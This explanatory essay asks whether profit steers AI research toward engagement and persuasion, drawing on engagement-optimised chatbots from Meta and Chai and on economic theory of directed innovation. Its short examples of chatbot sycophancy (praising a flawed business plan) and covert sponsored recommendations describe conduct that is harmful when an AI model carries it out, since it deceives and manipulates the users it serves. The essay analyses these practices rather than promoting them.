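# Do profit incentives steer AI development toward persuasion and engagement?

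## What would it mean for profit to steer AI toward engagement or persuasion?

Economists have long argued that profit influences which technologies get researched, because inventors tend to work on what they expect to sell. This theory, called directed technical change, concerns the direction of innovation rather than the total amount of research, and it applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as it does to drugs or engines. Some AI companies earn more when people spend longer with a product or buy what it recommends. The theory suggests that these companies will put research into holding attention and changing minds, perhaps at the expense of other abilities.

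Developers can tune the same underlying model to finish a task or to prolong the conversation. If someone asks for help with a job application, one version might draft the letter, point out a missing date and stop, while another might ask how the applicant feels about the job, offer to rehearse the interview and end every reply with a question. Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, has built something close to the second version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reworked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, over fifteen versions into characters for social chat. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement in randomised tests.

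The last version before the public launch did worse than the ordinary Llama on other tasks. It scored 50.5% against 68.0% on hard mathematics problems and 66.6% against 86.0% on short programming tasks, though the gap on school-level arithmetic was under three points. The team had mixed some of Llama's original training data back in to limit such losses. The comparison does not separate the effect of pursuing engagement from the effect that heavy retraining on any casual chat would have had. It also covers only one product. Meta still had the ordinary Llama, and these scores are not evidence that the company did less work on mathematics as a result.

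### Engagement, persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy

Engagement means how often, how long and how persistently people use a product. Meta's researchers measure it in two ways, over tests that last a week:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of the test's periods in which user $i$ was active, $S_i$ is that user's total use over the week, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user used the product at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore measures how regularly people use the product, and depth measures how much active users do. A notification that brings people back for ten seconds a day raises breadth and may well lower depth.

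The chatbot that holds the longest conversations can also differ from the one that brings back the most users. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the app generate several candidate replies and show the one that a small scoring model rated highest. When the scoring model predicted whether the user would keep talking, conversations grew 23.6% longer and retention after thirty days rose 12.1%. When it predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, conversations grew only 3.6% longer, but retention rose 24.7%.

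A company can truthfully deny that it pursues one kind of engagement while it tracks another. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are engagement in the sense used here, though they may also be a sign that the product is useful, which is how OpenAI interprets them.

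Persuasion is changing what someone believes, intends or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, the unfair kind. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the listener can examine and reject, whereas manipulation gets around that examination by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a type of manipulation. The study also measured attempts separately from successes. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or behaviour.

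Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user beyond what the facts warrant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model repeats a user's false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral question, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement can occur separately. For example, "Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia" agrees with the user without praise, while "What a sharp question, though the capital is Canberra" praises the user without agreeing.

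Each of the four can occur with little or none of the others, except that manipulation, when it works, is by definition a form of persuasion:

- A user plays a text adventure with a chatbot for an hour and returns the next evening. That is engagement, and no belief or decision is in play.
- A user asks whether to pay off a loan or invest the money, reads a four-line calculation, changes plan and closes the app. The chatbot has persuaded someone fairly, in under a minute.
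- A user asks for a hotel, and the chatbot recommends a sponsor's hotel without disclosing the payment. This takes one reply. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn of covert advertising of this sort.
- A user shares a business plan with an arithmetic error in it, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent. The user thought so already and leaves content.

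Engagement and persuasion may reinforce each other. Flattery might bring people back, and a longer conversation gives more chances to influence them, but experiments are needed to test whether either happens.

### What a company can direct

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a chatbot in layers. Profit incentives could change one layer without affecting the others.

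The developer first pre-trains the model. This means running an enormous body of text, and often images and audio, through it and adjusting its internal connections until it predicts such material well. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained for any particular task.

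Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, the developer can reward correctness instead. Developers can also choose rewards that favour engagement. Meta asked its annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

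The product is everything around the model, including the chat window, memory of past conversations, web access, notifications, usage limits, and advertising. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface and other software. Changes to the product can affect engagement even if the model stays the same. When Chai's researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. When Meta let users ask its characters for pictures, breadth rose by 1.7%. OpenAI has added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions, which presumably reduces engagement somewhat. Chai's scoring model falls between post-training and product because it selects among a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself.

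These layers differ in how much they reveal about the direction of research. Notifications take little invention, so sending too many of them is almost no evidence of what a company's scientists work on. Pre-training takes far more computing power and serves every product built on the model. Post-training is the most contested layer because developers can use it both to teach a model to hold attention and to teach it to reason better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in general ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

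### How the money comes in

With advertising, businesses pay to appear in front of users, who pay little or nothing. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads, so someone looking up recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. More conversations generally mean more places to put an ad.

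A flat subscription charges a fixed periodic fee regardless of use. The company collects the same amount from a subscriber who sends three messages a month as from one who sends three thousand, although the heavy user costs more in computing. Its income depends on whether people renew. A plan can also combine a subscription with advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the cheapest plan, Go, at $8 a month in the United States and includes it in the advertising test, while the more expensive plans carry no advertisements.

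Usage-based pricing charges for each unit of AI output or computation. It is common when a software firm builds another company's model into its product and pays for the text the model processes and produces. Revenue rises with volume, whether the extra text is useful or padding. Anderson and colleagues argue that this rewards continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Customers who watch their bills counter this incentive by trying to limit usage.

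### Four links in the argument

The claim that profit steers AI toward engagement or persuasion joins four smaller claims. Evidence for one of them does not establish the next.

1. Research follows expected profit. Economists have a formal model of this, in which inventors compare what different inventions would earn. Nobody has to intend the outcome. Companies often decide on updates by A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this procedure will implicitly select for models that keep users. But researchers also chase milestones. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, to a US Senate committee, names the industry's emphasis on matching human performance as a cause of its own, alongside its business models.

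2. Some AI revenue rises with engagement or persuasion. This is plausible for a chatbot that carries advertisements or earns a commission on sales. It is much less so for a program that sorts invoices, whose buyer would be happy never to talk to it.

3. That revenue is large enough, against other revenue, to move research. A company could earn a good deal from companion chatbots and still put most of its scientists on programming tools, if business customers promise more. The answer may also differ by layer. Attention might pay for a post-training team and leave pre-training alone, and Meta's characters did start from a model made for general use.

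4. The result is worse for society than the alternative. High engagement is no proof of harm, since people may return to a language tutor because they are learning. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral*, model a platform that uses AI to learn which products look better than they are. Consumers gain from the AI if the misleading appeal wears off quickly, and lose if it lasts. Harm can also reach people outside the transaction: in a model by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, recommendations that maximise engagement make voters more polarised, and political parties follow them.

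Suppose that some revenue rewards engagement and that the resulting products do harm. The right response depends on whether the sums are large enough to shift research. If they are too small, society has some bad products, and ordinary consumer protection is the natural remedy. If the money does shift research, society also loses the useful inventions that researchers would otherwise have made. That loss is much harder to observe, and banning the bad products would not by itself produce the missing inventions.

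### The main positions

Acemoglu and economists who share his view expect profit incentives to distort AI development. He argues that because digital advertising earns more when people use a platform more often and more intensely, companies have developed algorithms that boost engagement, often with emotionally charged material. He thinks generative AI will probably strengthen their ability to manipulate people. In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) argue that a conflict between a company's incentives and society's interests is one AI risk that people can generally foresee. They cite Amazon as a precedent, having found that its most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon disputes their conclusions and use of the data.

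Others argue that competition and user choice will make the most helpful product the most profitable over the years, because a chatbot that wastes people's time or flatters them into mistakes will lose them to a better one. OpenAI has made a version of this argument about ChatGPT, saying that people it genuinely helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul."

Companies that sell advertising make a narrower argument. OpenAI maintains that ads pay for wider access to free and cheap versions of its chatbot and do not influence the answers. If so, advertising changes the product but not the model's answers, and the relevant comparison is a chatbot without ads that offers less to people who cannot pay.

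## How does economic theory explain which technologies get invented?

An inventor choosing between two projects will usually pick the one that pays more. It is hard to predict what each will pay, because that depends on what other people invent. Their inventions change prices and make some further inventions easier. Economists took more than sixty years to develop the basic idea into a consistent model.

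### From Hicks to directed technical change

In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) asked why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. Wireless was the only clear example he could offer of an important capital-saving invention. He argued that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", which economises on whatever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive and inventors looked for ways to use less of it. Hicks called inventions prompted by price changes "induced" and all others "autonomous", and he saw no reason why autonomous inventions should be mainly labour-saving.

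Hicks did not model who does the research or how they profit from it. In the 1960s several economists, including Charles Kennedy and Paul Samuelson, tried to formalise the theory with models in which a firm can make labour more productive faster only by improving some other input, such as capital, more slowly. Acemoglu (2014) explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies* that the firms in these models chose whatever cut their current costs fastest, which is not the same as maximising profit and is hard to justify. But if the firms maximised profit instead, the models would have no solution. A firm that doubles both its inputs and their productivity quadruples its output, so a firm that takes prices as given can always gain by growing further.

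Around 1990, growth theorists built models that separate the inventor from the firms that use the invention. The inventor has a monopoly on it, and the monopoly profit pays for the research. *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu, 1997) lets researchers choose between technologies for skilled and unskilled workers. When more workers are skilled, tools for them have a larger market, so researchers put more effort into improving those tools. This could explain why American graduates' pay advantage grew in the 1980s even though graduates had become much more common. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) generalises the argument and applies it to cases such as the early industrial technologies that favoured unskilled workers and the European wage rises of the 1970s.

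### A model with two technologies

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) uses this framework to ask whether markets lead to the right direction of innovation. Its examples are pairs of technologies such as clean and dirty energy, or preventing and curing disease. To apply the model to AI, we use our own labels and call technology 1 "useful work" (AI that helps people finish tasks) and technology 2 "engagement" (AI that holds their attention).

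The economy has a fixed number of scientists, who each choose a field. A scientist who succeeds invents a new "machine" for that field. In AI, a machine might be a better way of finding errors in code, or a better way of picking the reply that keeps someone talking. She sells it at a markup $\mu$ over the cost of producing one more unit. If she charged more, imitators could undercut her, even though they produce the machine less efficiently. The number of machines invented in field $j$, $N_j$, measures how advanced the field is, and the direction of innovation is the ratio $n=N_2/N_1$.

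A scientist's expected income from field $j$ is $\eta_j N_j^{\delta}\pi_j$. Here $\eta_j$ is how easy discoveries are in that field and $\pi_j$ is the profit from one machine. The term $N_j^{\delta}$ captures path dependence: if $\delta$ is above zero, past advances make the next one easier. Scientists move towards whichever field pays more, and they stop moving when both pay the same:

$$\eta_1 N_1^{\delta}\,\pi_1=\eta_2 N_2^{\delta}\,\pi_2$$

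The two sides come together because profit per machine falls as a field advances. Suppose that more people take jobs that use engagement technology, such as designing chatbot characters or selling advertising. Anyone who invents a tool for them now has more customers, which is the market size effect. But these workers also produce more, so the price of what they produce falls. If they can offer advertisers twice as much space, each slot sells for less, and a tool that helps to fill it is worth less too. Writing $L_j$ for the amount of specialised labour that works with technology $j$, and leaving out the terms that stay constant, relative profit is

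$$\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}\;\propto\;\frac{L_2}{L_1}\times\left(\frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)^{-1/\sigma}\times\; n^{-1/\sigma}$$

The first term is the market size effect. The second and third are the falls in price caused by the extra labour and by better technology. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily the economy swaps the inputs tied to one technology for those tied to the other when relative prices change. If $\sigma$ is large, prices barely fall and the market size effect dominates. If $\sigma$ is below 1, prices fall so much that a larger engagement workforce shifts research away from engagement.

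The size of the response depends heavily on $\sigma$ and $\delta$. If the engagement workforce doubles relative to the workforce doing useful work, then with $\sigma=1.69$ and $\delta=0.23$, scientists move until the technology ratio $n$ is about 2.2 times its old level. With $\sigma=1.10$ and $\delta=0.07$, the ratio rises by only 8%. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.23$, it falls by about a third, because useful work has become relatively scarce and its price has risen enough to make improving it more profitable.

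It isn't obvious which of these cases is closest to AI. A chatbot that keeps someone company is a poor substitute for one that does the accounts, which suggests a low $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ describes the whole economy, and investors and customers can shift money between entertainment and office software even if no single user sees them as substitutes.

In Acemoglu's model, a rise in demand attracts research whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1, unlike a rise in the workforce. Suppose that advertisers move their budgets from television to chatbots. Buyers now want more of what engagement technology produces at any given price, so its price and sales both rise, which attracts research. The worry about advertising money therefore doesn't depend on a high $\sigma$, although a high $\sigma$ makes the response larger.

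Path dependence counteracts the effect of the falling price. Each 1% that engagement gains relative to useful work changes the relative return to engagement research by $\delta-1/\sigma$ per cent. With $\sigma=1.69$ and $\delta=0.23$, the relative return falls by 0.36%, so a lead tends to shrink. In the dynamic version of the model, all scientists work in the field that has fallen behind until the two fields reach their long-run ratio, and then they work in both.

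If $\delta$ exceeds $1/\sigma$, a lead raises the return to extending it, and research ends up in a single field that depends on the starting conditions. A high $\delta$ means, for example, that a company that has spent years recording what keeps its users talking may well find the next improvement easier than a newcomer would. But the condition is hard to meet, because with $\delta=0.23$, $\sigma$ would have to be above 4.3.

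### When the market picks the wrong direction

To judge the market's choice, Acemoglu compares it with that of an imaginary planner who can move scientists between fields but cannot change prices. The planner counts everything a better technology adds to the economy's output and subtracts the harm it does to others. Scientists count only the profit. With SP for the social planner's optimum and EQ for the market equilibrium, the two choices are related by

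$$\frac{n_{SP}}{n_{EQ}}=\left[\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2}\times\frac{1+\mu_2}{1+\mu_1}\times\frac{1-\tau_2}{1-\tau_1}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\delta\sigma}}$$

A result below 1 means that the market has pushed engagement too far relative to useful work.

Together, the two markup terms give the ratio of the two fields' profit margins. With a markup of $\mu$, the inventor keeps $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of each dollar of sales as profit, which is a third if $\mu=0.5$ and half if $\mu=1$. The split between profit and cost doesn't change how much good a dollar of sales does the buyer, but it matters a great deal to a scientist choosing a field. If useful work has a markup of 0.5 and engagement has a markup of 1, the markup terms come to one third divided by one half, or 0.67. Higher prices also reduce sales, which makes a high-markup field less attractive, but Acemoglu shows that on balance the market still directs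 too much research to it.

The externality $\tau_j$ is the harm that technology $j$ does to others, as a share of what improving it adds to output. If $\tau_2=0.10$, harms not reflected in the price cancel a tenth of the gain from better engagement technology. A benefit to others counts as a negative $\tau$. If progress in useful work helped people who never paid for it, it would lower the ratio in much the same way as harm from engagement does.

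The exponent, $\sigma/(1-\delta\sigma)$, measures how strongly research responds to a difference in rewards. A 1% lead lowers the relative return by only $1/\sigma-\delta$ per cent, so research has to shift a lot before the difference disappears. The exponent is 1 divided by $1/\sigma-\delta$. It can only magnify an existing distortion, because if the terms in the bracket multiply to 1, the result is 1 whatever $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are.

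Market size does not appear in the formula. A larger market, stronger demand and easier discoveries shift scientists toward a field just as much under the planner as under the market, so these factors cancel. If far more people want a chatbot to talk to than want help with their taxes, the planner would also put more scientists on conversation. Showing that profit has distorted AI therefore requires evidence of unequal markups or unequal externalities, not just evidence that engagement is lucrative.

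All this holds only if $\delta$ is below $1/\sigma$. Above that level, the planner also wants everyone in one field, but the market can settle on the other field.

### A worked example

The markups and externalities below are hypothetical. The values of $\sigma$ and $\delta$ come from Acemoglu's estimates for factory automation (1.69 and 0.23) and medical research (1.10 and 0.07), and AI may not resemble either.

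Suppose markups are equal, useful work has no externality and engagement has an externality of 0.10. The bracket is then 0.9 and the exponent is 2.76, so the optimal ratio is $0.9^{2.76}$, or about 0.75, times the market ratio. If markups are instead 0.5 for useful work and 1 for engagement, with the same externalities, the bracket falls to $0.67\times0.9=0.6$ and the optimal ratio falls to 0.24 times the market ratio.

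$n$ compares levels of technology, and the last column of the table converts it into a number of scientists. In the model, the number of scientists in a field varies with $N_j^{1-\delta}$. The column assumes the market splits 100 scientists equally and shows how many the planner would keep on engagement.

| Case | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\tau_2$ | $\sigma$ | $\delta$ | $n_{SP}/n_{EQ}$ | Engagement scientists, out of 100 |
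|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | equal | equal | 0.10 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 44 |
| Unequal markups only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 30 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 25 |
| Both, weaker response | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 36 |
| Markups reversed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 65 |

With these numbers, the markups matter more than the harm, partly because the markups are further apart. The result still suggests that someone worried about the direction of AI should care about profit margins as well as damage to users. With the same harm and markups, the answer can be 0.24 or 0.54, depending on how readily research responds.

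In the last row, useful work has the higher markup, so the planner would want more engagement research than the market provides, despite the harm. The theory does not imply that the market favours engagement. If companies earn higher margins on programming tools than on companion chatbots, the markup effect shifts research away from engagement, and the market would do too much engagement research only if the harm were large enough to outweigh that effect.

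The formula is also less exact for large distortions than for small ones. It holds $\tau$ fixed, but $\tau$ depends on each technology's share of the economy's output, which changes as scientists move between technologies. The ratio also doesn't measure how much society loses. For factory automation, Acemoglu estimated an optimal ratio 18% below the market's but a loss equivalent to only about 1% of consumption.

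### How well the model fits AI

Acemoglu's model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who works on engagement is one fewer on useful work. He notes that it would be straightforward to let the supply of scientists respond to what they earn, but he leaves this out. The assumption is roughly true of an AI company over a few months, when it has a given number of experienced researchers and a given stock of chips. It is much less true over several years, because revenue from engagement can pay for more of both. The balance between engagement and useful work could then be wrong even though useful AI had lost nothing in absolute terms. The loss would instead fall on the occupations that the extra researchers had left.

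A harder problem is that the model treats the technologies as separate. In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that research on one technique produces knowledge "specific to one particular process". If that were true of AI, a laboratory that improved its companion chatbot would learn nothing of use for its programming assistant. Acemoglu does allow some spillover in the version of the model that runs over time. With $\delta=0.23$, a 10% advance in engagement technology makes research on useful work nearly 4% more productive. The planner then has to count these spillovers too, and *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* shows that the optimal ratio generally no longer has a simple formula.

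Pre-training supplies general ability that both products use, which links them more closely than a spillover would. The two-technology framework fits post-training better, because developers have to choose what to reward at that stage.

The externality is probably the part of the model that fits AI engagement least well. In the model, harm depends on how advanced a technology is, and each doubling of that level does the same proportional damage. Acemoglu chose this for simplicity. Harm from engagement seems more likely to depend on how many hours people spend, who they are, and whether the company uses every technique it knows. A technique for prolonging conversations harms nobody until a company deploys it. Harm might also start suddenly, if only later versions are good enough to influence anyone.

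For energy, Acemoglu filled a similar gap by taking an estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide and assuming that emissions rise in step with dirty technology. He got an externality of 0.13 when he counted damage to the United States alone and 0.94 when he counted damage to the whole world. At 0.94, the planner would stop almost all research on fossil fuels. A similar calculation for engagement would need an estimate of the damage done by an hour of use, and the result would depend just as much on whose losses were counted.

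It is also unclear whether harm to the user counts as an externality. The price people are willing to pay for a companion chatbot already reflects its harm to them if they understand that harm, but not if they misjudge it. With advertising, the buyer is the advertiser, whose payment need not reflect what the user loses. The user can still leave, though, and a company that expects this has a reason to care about that loss. Because the advertiser is the buyer, the markup on a free chatbot has to mean the gap between what advertisers pay and what it costs to serve them, and the economic model has no separate place for a user who pays nothing.

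Scientists may also follow fashion rather than profit. Acemoglu would model a research fad as a mistaken belief about $\eta$, with researchers thinking that discoveries in one field are easier than they are. Such a fad could misdirect research even with equal markups and no externalities, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether money or fashion was the cause.

### Crowding into hot fields

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, describe how competition sends too many researchers into "hot" fields, those with the highest expected return per researcher. This distortion arises in their model even when inventors have no mistaken beliefs and capture the full social value of what they invent, or the same share of it in every field.

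Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems, one with a high value $z_H$ and one with a low value $z_L$. One researcher solves a problem with probability $p$, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability $q$, which is less than $2p$ because they sometimes duplicate each other's success. If the two are equally likely to win the race, both choose the high-value problem whenever

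$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,z_H\ge p\,z_L$$

Society, however, gains from having both of them there only if

$$(q-p)\,z_H\ge p\,z_L$$

Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth $150 million or one worth $100 million. One researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If both choose the larger problem, each expects to earn about $56 million. Switching to the smaller one would bring $50 million, so neither switches. The expected value of their work is $112.5 million, compared with $125 million if they split up. The researcher who joins the larger problem adds only $37.5 million to the total, and the rest of her expected earnings comes from reducing what her rival can expect to earn.

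Two more effects appear once researchers can move on to new problems. When one of them solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources switching to another, and the winner ignores that loss. Competitors also rush too much, because one who waits will probably lose a valuable problem to someone else. For society, the problem can still be solved next year, which is a reason to spread researchers across more problems.

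Patents do not solve this, because the trouble is that nobody owns the problems and patents only give ownership of solutions. In a rough calculation using earlier estimates of what patents are worth, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the market achieved about 28% of the best possible value, falling to about 17% as the cost of switching approached zero. Both figures depend on the assumptions that the supply of researchers is fixed and that new problems arrive regardless of which old ones get solved. In a simpler version, where researchers never move on, the best allocation was at most about 20% better than the market's.

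The conclusion that a large market is not a distortion by itself depends on whether scientists are racing for the same invention. In Acemoglu's model, scientists in the same field invent different machines, so one scientist's success doesn't eliminate another's chance. If they are racing for the same invention, high rewards alone can attract too many of them. AI development includes both situations. Several laboratories may compete to build the first agent that can run a company's accounts, but a company tuning its chatbot to its own users is not obviously racing anyone.

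A field can also attract researchers because its problems are easy, even if each solution is worth little. Engagement research has some of this appeal, since a company such as Meta can learn within a week whether a change made people use the product more. But researchers crowd into whichever field offers the highest return, and if that is programming assistants, crowding draws them away from engagement.

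## Does invention follow the money in practice?

The theory is hard to test because good inventions create their own markets. If a company discovers an effective migraine drug and sales of migraine drugs then rise, research and revenue increase together even though the research came first. Economists therefore look for markets that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to science, such as a change in the law or an ageing population. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine and energy, where economists can see what researchers were working on from records of clinical trials, drug approvals and patents.

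### Vaccines, drugs and cancer trials

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three changes in American vaccine policy. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Officials wanted more people to take existing vaccines, and Finkelstein checked that the policies were not responses to a scientific advance.

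She compared the six diseases these policies affected with diseases they did not affect. The policies led to a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials (tests on humans), beginning about a year after each change. For every extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies invested about six cents more a year in developing vaccines. But she found no effect on earlier stages of research, as measured by animal trials and patents. Her records of those stages were poorer, so she may have missed a small effect. Acemoglu suggests another reason, that the companies already had the scientific knowledge they needed. If AI resembles vaccines in this respect, revenue from engagement would change post-training and products fairly quickly but might never affect more basic research.

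Companies pursued profitable research whether or not it was worthwhile for society. Finkelstein concluded that for most of the diseases, the additional research was wasteful because companies were spending money to take customers from one another. In one case, though, the new research brought larger benefits than getting more people to take the existing vaccine would have.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects drug development. They estimated how much people of each age spend on each type of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how each market would change as the population aged. Between 1970 and 2000, the market for drugs that young people take shrank, while the market for those that middle-aged people take grew. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4% more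 new non-generic drugs. The response was at least as large for drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States, which suggests that companies were doing more than making minor variations on old products.

Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for drugs grew by 1%, the number of new drugs rose by about 4%. "Potential market" here means what sales would be if only the population changed. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to revenue. Acemoglu and Linn also found that research responded 10 to 20 years before the market changed. A drug company can predict how many 60-year-olds there will be in 2045 by counting today's 40-year-olds. An AI company has no comparable way to predict what advertisers will pay for space in a chatbot, so it may react later, or bet on a market that never appears.

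Later estimates are much lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.3% more new drugs, or about one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They used worldwide rather than American sales, and isolated the part of market growth that came from changes in national income and in deaths from each group of diseases. They offer several explanations for the weak response. Companies may have used up the easiest ideas, regulatory approval may have become more expensive, and a larger market attracts competitors who push down profit margins.

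The size of the effect also depends on what is counted. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood studied Medicare Part D, which subsidised prescription drugs for older and disabled Americans. According to Dubois and colleagues, they found that a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. A company can start many more trials without finding many more drugs that work. In AI, the number of researchers or chips assigned to a product might likewise rise much faster than the product improves.

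Revenue can also increase the amount of research without much affecting its direction. Dubois and colleagues note that if it is cheaper for a company to spend its own cash than to raise money from investors, higher current sales will pay for more research, whatever the company expects to sell in the future. For example, an AI company could use the profits from a companion chatbot to fund work on mathematics.

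In cancer research, companies seem to favour quick results as well as large markets. They usually have to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time if the patients would otherwise die soon. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for the trial in patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the trial in patients with early cancer, which took 18 years. A company usually applies for a patent before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the patent's 20 years.

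Budish and colleagues counted 11,923 trials from 1973 to 2011 that were open to patients whose cancer had spread, 6,083 that were open to patients with localised cancer, and only 523 that aimed to prevent cancer. These numbers alone don't show a distortion, since there might be fewer promising ideas for treating early cancer. But some cancers have an accepted early sign that a treatment works, so a trial need not wait to see how long patients live. Among those cancers, research did not favour patients with short survival times. The bias toward short trials was also stronger in private research than in public research. Budish and colleagues estimate that the delays led to the loss of 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003.

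They could not tell how much of this came from patents and how much from impatient managers. Patents probably matter less for chatbots than for drugs, but impatience could matter just as much. A company can measure engagement within a week, but may need years to find out whether an AI tutor improved someone's education. Impatience would therefore favour engagement over tutoring, but not over programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds.

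The cancer study is also the only evidence Acemoglu knows of on whether higher markups attract research, a question central to the worked example in the previous section. He treats the longer patent protection for late-stage drugs as a higher markup. That is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because no one in the study changed markups and measured how researchers responded.

### Fuel prices and cotton

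*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) examined American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. Inventors also produced more when they had better existing knowledge to build on, which Popp measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones.

Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found a similar pattern in old Sears catalogues. As Acemoglu and Linn recount, the typical air conditioner became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but not much more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990 its cost hardly changed, but it became much more efficient, which Newell and his colleagues attribute to higher energy prices. They found no significant effect on the total amount of technological progress, because engineers had improved a different feature. A similar change in AI could be hard to notice, because models would still be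 improving in some way.

*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examines car patents across 80 countries. When companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. They also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before, and were influenced by what other companies had invented. A car maker with decades of engine patents will therefore respond to a fuel tax, but its past work also makes it more likely to keep patenting engines.

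Research can also change direction again when prices do. Acemoglu describes how green technology patents surged while natural gas was expensive and declined after the American shale boom made gas cheap. This is some reason to think that if advertising did move AI research toward engagement, the research could move back after advertising became less profitable.

Shortages can direct research toward specific problems. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut off Britain's supply of cotton from the South, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which did not suit their spinning machines. W. Walker Hanlon found a burst of new patents for spinning, but no similar burst for weaving or outside textiles. Jacob Moscona studied the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion that ruined much farmland in the American Midwest in the 1930s, and found that inventors worked more on the crops that had suffered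 most, although a damaged crop might seem a poor market. According to Acemoglu, the theory predicts this when substitution is difficult (an elasticity of substitution below 1).

### Estimating the size of the response

To apply his model, Acemoglu estimated path dependence, $\delta$, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, using data from three earlier studies. For automation, he used patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015 and compared countries whose workforces were ageing at different rates. An ageing country has fewer people to do manual factory work, so its companies want more robots. For health, he used medical articles about 279 diseases and how much illness each one causes in each country. For energy, he used Aghion and colleagues' data on car patents and fuel prices.

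With two technologies, his equation amounts to

$$\ln f = a+\delta\ln n+\chi\ln z+\lambda\,\Delta\ln z$$

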